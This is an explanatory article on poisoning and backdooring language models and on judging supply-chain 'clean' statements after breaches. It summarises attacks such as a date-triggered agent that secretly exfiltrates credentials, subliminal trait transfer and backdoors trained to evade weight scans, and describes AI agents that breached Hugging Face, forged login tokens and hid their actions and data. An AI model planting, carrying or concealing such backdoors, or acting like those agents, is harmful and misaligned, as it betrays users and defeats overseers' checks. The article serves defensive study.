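Developers usually *pretrain* a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web, then *fine-tune* it on a smaller set of selected examples, such as conversations. Early studies of poisoning assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so this assumption made them look harder to poison.

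The assumption turned out to be wrong, at least for simple backdoors. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text and trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

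Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured the effect using *perplexity*, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted a rise of 50 as noticeable damage. With 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not work. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no noticeable protection.

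The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in two other tests. In one, a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of training steps that include poisoned examples, and that larger models offset the dilution because they learn from fewer examples.

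Gibberish is a very simple behaviour to teach, however. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex way of stealing data. The largest model Souly and colleagues tested was also far smaller than today's best, and they did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language switch.

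An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a planted web comment would get that far. They inserted text into stored copies of web pages and ran the pages through the filters used to build an open training set. About 3.4% of pages had comments, text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted ones, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters. Together, these rates mean that about 0.13% of pages would carry a planted comment into the training set. To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, roughly 6,300 of which would have comments. Automated commenting could manage this, but the estimate assumes the attacker can post in every comment section, and some sites require an account.

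### Poisoning agents

Teaching an agent to take a harmful action seems to require much more poisoned data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent. For 92.7% of prompts that mentioned a folder path containing a certain company's name, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries. It almost never did so without this trigger, and its scores on ordinary tests matched those of a clean model.

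At that rate, the poison amounted to about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as in the gibberish experiment. If each document had the chance of surviving that Graf and colleagues give, an attacker would have to try about 370 million pages. Hu and colleagues also tested 2,500 poisoned documents, with a rare string of characters as the trigger. In a single training run, the agent then issued the command for 1.4% of prompts. This backdoor is weak, but it may be enough for an attacker if thousands of people use the agent.

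The two studies found opposite trends with model size. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were easier to backdoor, with the success rate rising from 13.1% on the smallest model to 92.7% on the largest. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and found that larger models lost more of it during later training. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while one ten times larger kept under 15%. Learning a fixed command is very different from learning a mild preference, and Graf and colleagues used smaller models, so neither trend reliably predicts how the largest models will behave.

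Planting a backdoor in an agent takes fewer poisoned examples during fine-tuning than during pretraining. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that works normally until the date reaches a chosen year, then adds a hidden tool call that sends out the user's credentials, while its reply mentions only the legitimate work. Across 161 training runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and 750 examples making up 49% of the data also failed. Success became common at about 1,000. Near the threshold, the outcome depended largely on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random starting point ended with almost the same training error, but the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

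Clean examples helped keep the backdoor hidden. Without the trigger, 31 of 36 backdoored models showed almost no backdoor behavior when there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones.

The attacker in *SilentCall* publishes the finished model, but an attacker could also tamper with an honest developer's data. Developers often fine-tune agents on recordings of other agents at work. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that someone who plants instructions where those agents work can make them misbehave, and the developer then collects the bad behaviour along with the good as ordinary training data.

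### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In all these experiments, a person who knew what to look for could have recognised a poisoned example. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They keep only the answers that consist entirely of numbers in the right format. They then fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on these lists and ask for its favourite animal. The student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning. No reviewer could find a reference to cats in the data, which contain only numbers.

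Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student shared a base model, but it almost vanished when they trained a Qwen model on numbers from GPT-4o. They explained this with a theoretical result. Training the teacher to love cats moves its weights in some direction. If the student starts from the same weights, training it to imitate any of the teacher's outputs, even numbers, tends to move its weights in a similar direction. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers a related explanation, that the link between a trait and certain numbers is close to random, so a student can pick up the trait from the numbers only if its internal structure contains the same link.

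Later findings differ on how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depends on the size of the *adapter*, a small set of added weights that developers often train instead of the whole model, and that it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. In one test, 50.4% of a student model's answers named wolves when it was given the system prompt used in training, compared with 12.9% when it was given no system prompt.

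Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when they trained all the weights of a small model. They also found it between models with different starting weights, training text, sizes and designs. The effect therefore doesn't require a shared base model, but it is much stronger with one. With the same base model, 97% of students named the animal with a higher probability than any control student, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training text differed, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. Most of these models were small, and the strongest transfers between different models often followed long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

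Earlier studies found that backdoors can pass in the same way as harmless animal preferences, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026). An attacker could also plant a trait by selecting existing records, without writing new ones. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) examines datasets in which each record pairs a better answer with a worse one. The attacker measures how much a hidden instruction, such as one to be cruel, would raise a model's preference for the better answer, and keeps only the pairs with the largest increase. Training on these pairs strengthens the trait, even in other kinds of models. Every selected record is genuine, so it would still match a digest from the original collection.

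In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) turned subliminal learning into a more practical attack. They told a teacher model to love a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary questions briefly. They then removed every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns for the subject, or that another model flagged as showing any affection for it. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching concise answers. After training on it, models from families other than the teacher's often named the United Kingdom as their favourite country.

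This attack's effectiveness depends on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 was about as effective as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Mixing in trusted data should therefore weaken the attack, although this does little against the simpler backdoors. Developers who get most of a fine-tuning dataset from a single supplier are probably the most exposed.

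### Searching the data

A filter for poisoned text has to find a few poisoned documents among many clean ones. Suppose 250 of 10 million documents are poisoned, and a filter catches 99% of them (its *recall*) but also wrongly flags 1% of the clean documents. It flags about 248 poisoned documents and about 100,000 clean ones, so only about one in 400 flagged documents is poisoned.

This matters little if the developer discards everything flagged, because that loses only 1% of the data. But if someone has to confirm each case, at a minute per case, the work takes about ten months. A single flag is also very weak evidence that anyone has attacked the dataset.

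Missed documents are the greater danger. A filter with 50% recall would leave 125 of 250 poisoned documents in the dataset. Souly and colleagues found that 100 were too few for an attack and 250 were enough, but they tested nothing in between. An attacker who expects the filter can also plant more.

| Recall of the filter | Left from 250 poisoned documents | Number to plant so that 250 remain |
|---|---|---|
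| 99% | 2 or 3 | 25,000 |
| 90% | 25 | 2,500 |
| 50% | 125 | 500 |
| 6% | 235 | 266 |

A filter's recall figure applies only to the kind of poison used to measure it. Draganov and colleagues first tried their filters on a dataset with an older backdoor that uses a conspicuous nonsense word. Counting unusual words and having a language model read the examples each caught all the poisoned examples. On the Phantom Transfer datasets, no filter caught more than 6%, about the same as the share of clean examples that the filters wrongly flagged. This was true even when the researchers told the language model exactly how the attack worked and which subject it promoted.

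Four other methods looked for outliers by turning each example into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then searching for a group that stood apart from the rest. The trained models still named the attacker's subject in 30% to 82% of answers. The test was hard for these methods because every example in the datasets was poisoned, so there was no clean majority to compare against. A classifier trained on samples of the actual poison stopped the attack for one of four subjects, but a real defender wouldn't have those samples.

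*Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes rewriting the training text as a defence, since this might remove poison without the need to find it. How well this works depends on the type of poison. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims, as expected, since a rewriter is meant to keep the meaning. When Draganov and colleagues had another model rephrase every answer, the attack usually weakened but still worked.

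A more promising approach looks for the trait in the dataset as a whole. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes a program that searches for an instruction that would explain the data. Given the preference pairs selected for cruelty, the program recovered a sentence about delivering "maximum suffering to others". A reviewer can understand such a sentence at once, even if every record looks harmless. The method still needs testing against an attacker who selects data to mislead it.

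Tracing *influence* means estimating which training examples a model's output depends on. It could identify the examples that caused a bad answer, but only after someone has noticed the answer. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses a related method to recognise inputs that set off a backdoor. Each detector's score is how often it ranks a triggered input as more suspicious than a normal one, where 0.5 is chance. On a simple, well-learned trigger, this method and most of its rivals scored above 0.94. The rivals, which use only the model's internal activity, did worse on a trigger that depended on context.

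### Examining the trained model

The team can also train the model and check it for a backdoor. Ordinary benchmarks are almost useless for this because they rarely contain the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues compared poisoned and clean models on four tests of safety and factual accuracy and could not reliably distinguish them.

Questioning the model directly can reveal some traits. Draganov and colleagues asked their models questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" and used another model to judge whether anything seemed wrong. This test flagged a model every time if it always showed the planted preference, but it also flagged a clean model 30% of the time. The test did much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

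Another approach is to look for the trigger in text the model generates. Microsoft's Trigger-in-the-Haystack scanner has the model write freely, because it may repeat poisoned examples it has memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples related to Harry Potter, and it would not have triggered the backdoor. When the trigger is a topic rather than a fixed phrase, the model has no exact wording to repeat.

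Pallakonda and colleagues had more success by raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's choices more random. At a very high temperature, their backdoored agents made the malicious call in about 2% to 4% of conversations that didn't contain the trigger. The clean model never made that call in 12,000 trials. But the researchers had the advantage of knowing which call to look for, which a defender usually wouldn't have.

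Training moved the poisoned models' weights 1.5 to 2.2 times as far as it moved those of a clean model trained in the same way. To make this comparison, the defender has to train that clean model, which requires an honest description of the publisher's method and data.

Inspecting a model's internals can work well, but an attacker who knows about the inspection may be able to evade it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a scan that reads the trigger from the weights without running the model. The scan identified part of the correct trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then trained models to avoid the part of the network that the scan reads. The scan found none of the 16 triggers in these models, and in the eight that Khilar disguised with random noise, the backdoor worked every time. Traces of the trigger remained in the other eight,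 so a better scan might find those triggers, but an attacker could adapt to that scan too.

Even without such an attacker, it is hard to know where to look. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a model whose makers planted a harmless trigger in pretraining, a Latin phrase that makes it switch from English to French. A detector trained to recognise the language inside the model reported English through most of the later layers, although the model was about to write French, because the signal was in a form the detector could not read. In similar models, *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that separated prompts with a trigger from others almost perfectly. But the researchers already knew the triggers, and switching off some of these features would not disable the backdoor because they did not control the behaviour.

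| Check | What the defender needs | Result | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having a model read the examples | The dataset | Caught every example of an older backdoor | Caught under 6% in Phantom Transfer |
| Letting the model write freely | The trained model | Can expose memorised triggers | 1 relevant sample in 512 for a topic trigger |
| High temperature | The trained model | Malicious call in 2–4% of conversations, none from the clean model | None with an unknown call |
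| Scanning the weights | The trained model | 14 of 14 triggers | 0 of 16 when the attacker knew the scan |
| Checking tool calls | The agent's calls as it makes them | Caught every copy of one malicious call | None with other malicious calls |

The last check in the table examines the agent's tool calls rather than looking for the backdoor itself. Pallakonda and colleagues used a small classifier to screen every call and a language model to decide whether the user's request justified the most suspicious ones. Together they caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones, or about 17 a day for an agent that makes 1,000 legitimate calls a day. Hu and colleagues also recommend checking actions before they run, because the agent has to issue the harmful command whatever the trigger was. The method does not protect against a backdoor that only changes what the model writes,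 such as one that makes it recommend a fraudulent website.

### What theory rules out

Some backdoors are undetectable even in principle, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In their proof, the attacker is a dishonest company that trains a model for a customer.

One of their proofs uses digital signatures and applies when the customer can only send inputs to the model and see its answers. The company takes an honest classifier *f* and adds a signature check. The new model gives the same answer as *f* unless certain details of the input form a valid signature, and then it gives the answer the company wants. The company holds the secret key, so it can slightly alter any input to include a signature. A customer who found an input that the two models answered differently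 would have forged a signature. If forging signatures is infeasible, no practical amount of testing can find the backdoor. Someone who could read the model's internals might notice the signature check, but they still couldn't create an input that triggers the backdoor.

Another proof covers a customer who sees everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to a method that computes many random features from each input and then trains only a simple final step. The company training the model uses the agreed data and procedure, but chooses the "random" numbers so that they follow a secret pattern. Nobody can feasibly distinguish these numbers from honest ones without the secret. A customer could therefore confirm that the company used exactly the approved data and still receive a backdoored model. The proof does not cover how developers train large language models, and it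 assumes the attacker controls the random numbers.

An attacker who can only poison data is in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attacks in which the secret rule for what counts as a trigger affects training only through the labels (the answers attached to the examples). The proof is that if training on *m* labelled examples installs the backdoor, the trained model has learned the rule, because it responds to triggers and ignores other inputs. A defender with *m* labelled examples can therefore run the same training and learn the rule equally well. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's training fails too.

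Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One secret rule depended on a single number in a list of 16. The attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. Another rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, and accuracy stayed at about 50% for both sides, which is chance.

The result offers limited reassurance because the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and someone who has just received a dataset doesn't know that a trigger exists. Kaneko got usable examples from a program that searches a backdoored model for its trigger, but this usually failed when the trigger combined ten separate phrases. The proof also doesn't cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has tailored to a secret key.

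A defender who can't find a backdoor might still try to remove it, most obviously by training the model further on clean data. This has had mixed results. It slowly weakened the language switch in Souly and colleagues' experiment, but Hu and colleagues' backdoors survived every later stage of training. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes an agent backdoor that such retraining barely affected.

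*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that for some tasks a defender can neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. The defender never shows the model the suspicious input. Suppose the correct answers follow a linear rule *f*, so that *f*(*x* + *r*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*r*), and that the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. To learn *f*(*x*), the defender picks a random *r*, asks the model about *x* + *r* and about *r*, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each question on its own is completely random, so a trigger hidden in *x* never reaches the model. If the model is wrong on 1% of all inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time, and the defender can reduce this by repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common answer.

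The defender doesn't need to see the weights or the training data, so the method can work even against undetectable backdoors. But it requires a task whose correct answers follow a known mathematical pattern. The team's model answers customers' questions, and nobody knows how to split a refund question into random questions whose answers combine into the right reply.

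## Judging a statement that a supply chain is clean

After an attack, a company usually tells its customers briefly what they can still use. Few of them see the checks behind that statement, so its exact wording matters. In its notice of 16 July 2026, Hugging Face reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets and Spaces, but called its container images and published packages "verified clean". Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the company hadn't seen evidence of tampering with any of these, which understates the check on the images and packages. SANS Internet Storm Center overstated the finding on public models, datasets and Spaces by reporting as fact that nobody had tampered with them.

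Hugging Face's wording also became stronger. In the summary of its 27 July timeline, which Schneier quotes, the company says that apart from five datasets, no customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages "were affected". It may have had better evidence by then, but the summary doesn't mention comparing the models or datasets with earlier copies.

### Six questions to ask

A reader can test a statement that a supply chain is clean by asking which items and period it covers, who reviewed the items, which records the reviewers used, what they compared the items with, and what finding would have proved the statement wrong. Someone writing such a statement can use the same questions as an outline.

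The items that a statement lists as clean may need interpreting. Hugging Face's site contained malicious datasets during the attack because the agents had uploaded them, so the claim about public datasets can only mean that the agents didn't alter other people's datasets.

The period should begin with the earliest sign of the intruder. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, but the first action the company recovered was on 9 July, so records from before 9 July are the safer choice.

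Asking what finding would have refuted a statement is the quickest way to recognise an empty one. If a company writes that it has "reviewed its systems and remains confident in them", it's hard to think of a result that would have contradicted this. But a digest comparison fails if one byte of a file has changed.

| Question | Hugging Face's images and packages | Hugging Face's public models and datasets | LiteLLM's packages |
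|---|---|---|---|
| Which items? | Container images and published packages | All of them | 20 listed versions |
| Which period? | Not given for the comparison | Not given for the search | Releases before the attack of 24 March |
| Compared with what? | Expected digests | No comparison reported | Source code on GitHub |
| By whom? | The company, with unnamed outside specialists helping the investigation | The same | LiteLLM, with a review by Veria Labs |
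| Which records? | Digests, location not given | Logs | Published digests and source versions |
| What would have refuted it? | A digest that didn't match | Signs of a change that the owner hadn't made | A file that differed from the source, or a known sign of the malware |

### Hugging Face's images, packages and source code

According to noze, Hugging Face's review found that the published images and packages matched their expected digests. This is the right kind of check, but it isn't clear from the public summaries of the review where the company kept those digests. The match is strong evidence if they were in an account that none of the stolen credentials could open, but nearly worthless if they were on the clusters or in the source code, which the agents could change.

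Customers can check much of the claim about the packages. Anyone with a lock file containing digests from before 9 July has a record that the agents couldn't alter. PyPI also shows when each version was uploaded, so outsiders can look for unexpected releases during the attack. Customers can check public container images against earlier digests too, if they recorded them. Only the company can check the unpublished images it runs on its own machines.

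The source code is harder to judge, because the agents had permission to change it. noze reports that the review found no unauthorised commits (saved changes), branches or workflow changes. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports only that the company found no unauthorised change that shipped to users. This narrower claim fits better with the agents' draft pull request, whose branch no longer exists.

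Reviewers of source code also can't rely on the names attached to changes. Git, the system that records the changes, lets people enter any author and date they like, as the attackers who altered Trivy's pipeline steps did. Reviewers need GitHub's own log of which account sent each change, and they have to ask the account's owner about anything unexpected. If a developer's laptop holds a copy of the repository from before the attack, reviewers can use it to confirm that the old history is unchanged, and then read only what came later.

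In its 16 July notice, Hugging Face said it was working with outside forensic specialists, but not whether they had repeated the digest comparison. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* found no public report from them by 16 August. METR and Redwood Research also investigated the incident from outside, Redwood Research without payment. But they studied how the agents behaved at OpenAI, mostly between 7 and 13 July, and their work doesn't establish whether Hugging Face's images are clean. The evidence for that still comes mainly from Hugging Face itself, though it has published far more detail than most victims do.

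### The database, the models and the datasets

Digests can't show whether anyone has copied a file, because copying leaves the file unchanged. The agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private repositories, and every file in them could still match its digest. A company that calls its supply chain clean has not said what an intruder took.

Investigators need logs to learn what an intruder read or copied. The agents got into an internal database belonging to the dataset server. noze reports that they read it but never wrote to it, and that network flow logs rule out bulk extraction. Flow logs record which machines exchanged data and how much, but not what the data contained. They are good evidence against the theft of a whole database but much weaker evidence against small thefts, which can be serious. The 136 keys that the agents found in one Kubernetes secret would fit in a file smaller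 than a typical photo. The agents also sent some of their data out through datasets on Hugging Face itself, where it looked like ordinary traffic.

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the company found no database write from the machines it examined. This doesn't establish that the agents never wrote to the database, because they controlled machines in more than one cluster and could have used one that nobody examined. The database's own change log would be better evidence than logs from the machines that connect to it, provided the agents couldn't edit the change log.

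A log of blocked attempts doesn't show whether other attempts succeeded. Hugging Face's controls denied 84 operations against its stores of credentials and cluster keys, but the agents still got the secret with the 136 keys.

Hugging Face made its weakest claim about its public models and datasets, which are the largest part of what it offers. This is reasonable because the company publishes its own packages and can keep a record of each release, while users change their models and datasets all day. If a file differs from last week's backup, the owner probably updated it, but somebody still has to work out which differences the owners made.

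Login records would normally help show who changed a model, but in the last days of the attack the agents could forge login tokens. A change made with a forged token might have been logged under the owner's name, so a log entry from those days naming the owner is not enough to show that the owner made the change.

Hugging Face could strengthen the claim by comparing every public repository with a backup from before the attack and asking owners to confirm any change made while the agents could forge tokens. That would be a lot of work, but there are far fewer changes in two days than files on the site. Users who downloaded a model in June can also compare its digest with that of the same revision today.

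None of this suggests that the agents did alter anyone's model, which wouldn't have helped them find the solutions they were after.

### LiteLLM's checked releases

After the March 2026 attack, LiteLLM had the narrower task of determining whether users could safely go back to the versions before the two malicious ones.

According to the company's *Security Update*, staff downloaded each published file, computed its digest, searched it for known signs of the malware, and compared its contents with the matching version of the source code. The update lists 20 packages and 20 container images, all of which passed.

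The digests alone don't show that the files were clean, because LiteLLM computed them after the attack. They identify which files the staff examined and give users a trusted reference for later checks. Comparing the files' contents with the source code does provide evidence, because it can expose added files that nobody knew to search for.

That comparison relies on the source code being genuine, and the attackers had controlled a GitHub account at LiteLLM. The company reports that nobody pushed malicious code to the main branch. Outsiders can test this, because the tables list the fingerprint of the source version behind each release. Anyone who copied the repository before March can look up the same fingerprint in their own copy. They can then download a package and repeat the comparison, which takes perhaps an hour for a single release. Hugging Face's statement includes no such list, so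 LiteLLM's is much easier to disprove, and the fact that nobody has disproved it is stronger evidence that it is true.

The tables also show that a summary can claim too much. According to the text above them, LiteLLM checked every release from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 on both PyPI and Docker, but the list of packages starts at 1.81.3 and the list of images stops at 1.82.3. Someone using the 1.80 package would find no verdict on it, so it is safer to rely on the rows than on the sentence that introduces them.

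Eight version numbers appear in both tables. For four of them, the package and the image came from different versions of the source code, probably for an innocent reason, such as small fixes added before an image was declared stable. But anyone who compared the 1.82.0 package with the 1.82.0 image would find differences and might suspect an attack. Listing the source version for each artifact avoids this confusion.

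A match with the source code also covers less of an image than of a package, because it verifies only LiteLLM's own files. Checking the rest would require comparing the operating system with the base image and third-party packages with their digests.

A smaller problem is that the tables show only the first 16 of each digest's 64 characters. This is enough to catch any accidental change, but an attacker with enough computing power could try to make a malicious file whose digest starts with the same 16 characters. That would take around 18 billion billion attempts. Few attackers would bother, but publishing the full digests would take no extra effort.

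Dholakia and Jaff add that a security company, Veria Labs, independently reviewed the last 20 versions. They don't say whether Veria Labs repeated the comparison or read through the team's results. Reading the results might miss a mistake in the team's method that repeating the comparison would catch. Veria Labs was also advising LiteLLM on its new build pipeline, so it wasn't a complete outsider. LiteLLM named its reviewer, so a customer can ask Veria Labs what it did. LiteLLM had also hired Mandiant, Google's security company, to help examine how it builds and publishes its software.

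Dholakia and Jaff describe the result as "no indicators of compromise", a weaker claim than the tables' "confirmed clean". The weaker wording would suit a search for known signs of compromise. But the packages were compared with their source, which justifies a stronger claim, such as that each package contains what its source version contains.

Within three days of the attack, LiteLLM deleted roughly 6,000 old branches so that attackers couldn't misuse them. This was sensible, since the Red Hat attack two months later relied on temporary branches, but it could have made a later review harder. Branches can contain evidence, as the agents' branch at Hugging Face did, so a company should save a full copy of its repositories before deleting branches.

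### A claim based on prevention

Some companies argue that an attacker couldn't have changed anything. sysdesign-wiki's *When an AI agent came knocking* (2026), which summarises an account by the software company Datadog, describes malicious contributions that an AI agent sent to Datadog's open-source repositories. One of them ran code in a workflow that had permission to change the repository, so in principle the attacker could have altered the main branch or moved a release tag. But in all its repositories, Datadog requires a pull request for any change to a main branch and restricts who can write to tags. The workflow's permission wasn't enough to bypass these rules.

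An argument like this can be stronger than a search because it doesn't rely on anyone noticing a trace. It does require that the rules were in force that day and that the attacker had no account exempt from them. Outsiders can't easily check either condition, but the repositories are public, so anyone with an older copy can confirm that the main branch and the tags still lead to the code they expect.

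The argument also covers only the routes that the rules block. Red Hat protected its main branch too, but the attacker bypassed it by publishing from a temporary branch. A company that relies on prevention should list every route by which code can reach its users and the rule that blocks each one.

### How much a search that finds nothing is worth

A finding of "no evidence of tampering" can strongly support the claim that a supply chain is clean or not support it at all, depending on the *detection rate*, the share of real tampering that the search would have found.

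Suppose 1,000 companies have had similar break-ins, and the intruder altered something at 100 of them. If each company runs a search that catches 90% of tampering, 90 of those 100 companies find it and 10 don't. The 900 companies where nothing was altered also find nothing, so 910 companies announce that they have no evidence of tampering. The intruder did alter something at 10 of them, about 1%. If the search catches only 30% of tampering, 970 companies make the announcement, and something was altered at 70 of them, about 7%.

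In general, if *p* is the probability of tampering before the search and *d* is the detection rate, the probability that remains after a search finds nothing is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

The top of the fraction is the chance that tampering happened and the search missed it. The bottom is that chance plus the chance that no tampering happened. The formula assumes that the search never raises a false alarm.

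| Detection rate | Remaining probability if it was 10% before | Remaining probability if it was 50% before |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 50% |
| 30% | 7% | 41% |
| 90% | 1% | 9% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1% |

These values are illustrative, and neither Hugging Face nor LiteLLM has given a detection rate for its search. But they show that a weak search barely changes the initial estimate. The result also depends on that estimate. An initial estimate of 10% might be too low after an intruder has had write access, and a search that would reassure a company after a minor break-in may not be good enough.

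A good digest comparison has a detection rate close to 100%, at least for changes to the files on the list. The remaining doubt is mostly about whether the stored digests can be trusted. If there is a one in 20 chance that the intruder could also alter them, the detection rate is about 95%, and a comparison that finds no changes lowers a 10% starting probability of compromise to 0.6%. It's worth asking where Hugging Face kept its digests, because the location affects whether an intruder could alter them.

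Log searches can do far worse. At Hugging Face, a simple search first found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. If a search for tampering had the same detection rate and found nothing, it would lower a 10% probability of tampering only to 7.7%. The company says that even after investigators worked out how the agents scrambled their data, they deciphered only "most" of it. The figure of 17,600 actions counts only those they could recover.

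Checking a random sample is often almost useless. By November 2026, Hugging Face had about 3.27 million public model repositories. If an intruder had altered five of them and reviewers compared 1,000 chosen at random with a backup, the reviewers would have had about a 0.15% chance of checking any of the five. Starting with repositories that changed during the attack would work much better.

A company can measure its detection rate by having someone outside the review team alter 20 items without telling the team which ones. If the team's search finds 18, the best estimate is 90%, although with so few items the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. The test also covers only the hiding methods the tester thought to try, and a real attacker may use a different one.

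A second search helps if it can catch what the first missed. If two searches each catch 30% of tampering and miss the rest for unrelated reasons, together they catch 51%. A second search of the same incomplete logs adds almost nothing. For the same reason, an outside reviewer who works from separate records is more useful than one who rereads the company's.

Hugging Face's reconstruction was tested this way once, by accident. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, written by outside researchers and published on 25 September, describes a public store of over 80,000 attack records that the company hadn't known about. The company said they were duplicates of records it already had. If someone independent confirmed this, it would be good evidence that the company had missed little.

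In late March, Dholakia and Jaff reported that, as far as their investigation had shown, nobody could attack the LiteLLM gateway without logging in. The flaw that the company disclosed in April allowed such an attack, and several versions on the clean list had it. The list was still correct, because it concerned the attackers' malware and not ordinary flaws, but a user who read "clean" as "safe" would have been misled.

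### A model statement

A useful statement reports its findings separately, so that readers don't take a strong result for one group of items as evidence about another. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recommends separate sentences for what an intruder accessed, what they modified and what reached users. It also suggests marking findings as confirmed, assessed, unknown or corrected, with the last label used for dated changes to earlier claims. Hugging Face made several such changes to its own account. On 30 July, it stopped describing the five datasets as answer keys and said only that they seemed to be connected with the exercises.

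The statement below is for an invented company that hosts datasets and publishes software. All its details are made up.

> An intruder had access to our systems from 3 to 5 March. This statement reflects what we knew on 20 March, and we will date any corrections. We compared all 212 container images and 64 packages available between 1 and 8 March with digests recorded at their release. The intruder's credentials could not open the account that holds those digests. 275 artifacts matched. We had no digest for the other, the image worker-tools 4.2, and have withdrawn it. An outside company repeated the comparison, and its report and the full list of digests are attached. The comparison does not show that the artifacts are free of security flaws. We also searched the database's change log and found no changes by the accounts the intruder used. In a test, the same search found 18 of 20 changes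 that a colleague had made in secret. The intruder could read customer records for 31 hours and may have copied some. We found no transfer larger than 50 MB in our network logs, but we could have missed a smaller one. We recommend replacing any password or key that you stored with us before 6 March. The public datasets we host match our backup of 1 March, except for 1,904 that changed afterwards. We have asked their owners to confirm the changes, and 1,377 have done so. We have not examined whether any dataset would teach a model harmful behaviour, and a match with our backup does not answer that question.
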